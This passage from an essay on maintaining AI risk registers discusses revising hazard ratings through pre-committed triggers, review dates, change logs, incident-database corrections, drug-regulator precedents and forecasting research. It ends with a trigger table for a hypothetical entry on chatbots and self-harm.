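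A trigger is a rule, written in advance, about which evidence would change a rating. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) found that people choosing between a male and a female candidate for police chief tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones. Committing to the criteria beforehand removed the bias. Without a trigger, a register's owner who dislikes a new study could similarly decide after seeing it that studies of that type count for little. Triggers can't anticipate every kind of evidence, so raters should be allowed to depart from them if they explain why.

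Review dates prompt people to check ratings they might otherwise forget. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 medical reviews to see when new evidence became important enough to require an update. Half were out of date within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% before publication. AI products change much faster than most medical treatments, so a yearly review is probably the minimum for a chatbot hazard. A fixed date can also do harm if people wait for it to reconsider a rating after a newspaper has withdrawn a story the rating relied on.

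There is little direct evidence that change logs improve judgement, but the other remedies depend on them. Without a log, for example, nobody can check whether raters followed a trigger. Each entry should give the date, the old and new ratings, the evidence added or removed, and whether the rating changed because of new evidence, a change in the hazard or a new definition.

Murphy and Matthews would go further and replace overall scores with 64 observable factors. A rater would check whether anyone has tested for bias and how often biased decisions have occurred, instead of estimating how likely a biased decision is. This should make ratings easier to revise, because someone can update each fact separately. But a rater still has to decide how much each fact matters, and that decision can become an anchor too.

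### Closing a question and reopening it

Editors of the AI Incident Database face the same problem when later reporting contradicts an entry, although the database has no ratings to lower. Atherton and McGregor give the examples of a forged forensic report and a disputed deepfake. They tell editors to stop adding the material or to revise the record to reflect the doubt. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

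The guide also asks editors to correct errors openly and to leave a note if they change which event a record covers. But notes about most later developments are optional, so a reader may not be able to tell that an entry once made a stronger claim. If a risk register removes a rejected claim without a trace, someone who finds the original story a year later may add it again. The register should keep the entry, mark it "withdrawn" and state the reason.

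Atherton and McGregor advise editors to guard against bias by asking what evidence would change a classification and by separating what people knew at the time from what emerged later. This separation also protects the original rater, because a rating of 80% was reasonable before anyone knew that the logs were fake.

Drug regulators have more practice at closing questions that they may later reopen. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency reviewed pholcodine, a cough medicine suspected of making severe allergic reactions to muscle relaxants during surgery more likely. It found the evidence too weak to justify withdrawal, kept the drug on sale and asked for more research. A French study later found a higher risk of these reactions, and in December 2022 the agency's safety committee recommended withdrawing the drug. Because the agency had specified in 2011 what evidence was missing, regulators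 knew which findings would reopen the question.

Ratings can also come down. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The US Food and Drug Administration restricted the drug in 2010. After independent experts re-examined the results of a large trial and found no such increase, the agency lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, and it did not return to the market there. Similar evidence can lead to different actions, which is another reason to record the rating separately from the response.

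### The cost of revising too often

Raters can revise a rating often without making it less accurate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. Skilled forecasters may just happen to update that way, so the study doesn't prove that adopting the habit would make other people more accurate. The forecasters also learned whether they were right, which raters of AI harms often won't.

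Frequent rating changes mainly hurt readers. A company that designs safeguards around a "high" rating wastes money if the rating drops the next week and rises again a month later. People also stop reading notices that rarely matter. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006).

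A register's owner can avoid many of these problems by updating the working estimate whenever evidence arrives but changing the published label less often. Under Directive 203, for example, "likely" begins at 55%, so the label would keep changing if the estimate moved back and forth between 54% and 56%. The owner could wait until the estimate is five points past the boundary before changing the label. This delay should not apply when evidence is withdrawn or the danger is urgent.

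The log can also show whether raters are changing their minds too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If people update correctly, total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

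The rating that went from 20% to 80% and back has a movement of 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72. Its uncertainty began and ended at 0.16. One such case could be bad luck, but if a hundred entries start at 20%, their average movement should not be much above 0.16, even if the raters eventually learn the truth about every one. A higher average is a sign that they overreact, perhaps because they give news stories likelihood ratios that ignore how often newspapers withdraw them. If movement is well below the fall in uncertainty, the raters are probably reacting too little along the way.

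### Triggers for the invented entry

The owner of the entry "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm" could write these rules before any new evidence arrives.

| Development | Claim that the chatbot encouraged one person | Claim that chatbots contribute to self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Another article repeats a lawsuit | No change | No change |
| The provider's records match the family's logs | Raise if the logs contain encouragement | Little change |
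| A newspaper withdraws its story about the logs | Recalculate without the story | Recalculate if the rating used it |
| A company settles without admission | No change | No change |
| An appeals court upholds a verdict on causation | Raise if the verdict relied on the encouragement | Raise for that case only |
| A large controlled study finds no increase in self-harm | No change | Lower for the systems and users studied |
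| The review date arrives with no new evidence | No change | No change; log the review |

When a new model version is released, the ratings for the five events should stay as they are, because the events still happened. But the owner should state which versions the evidence concerns, and rate the new version separately instead of copying the old rating.
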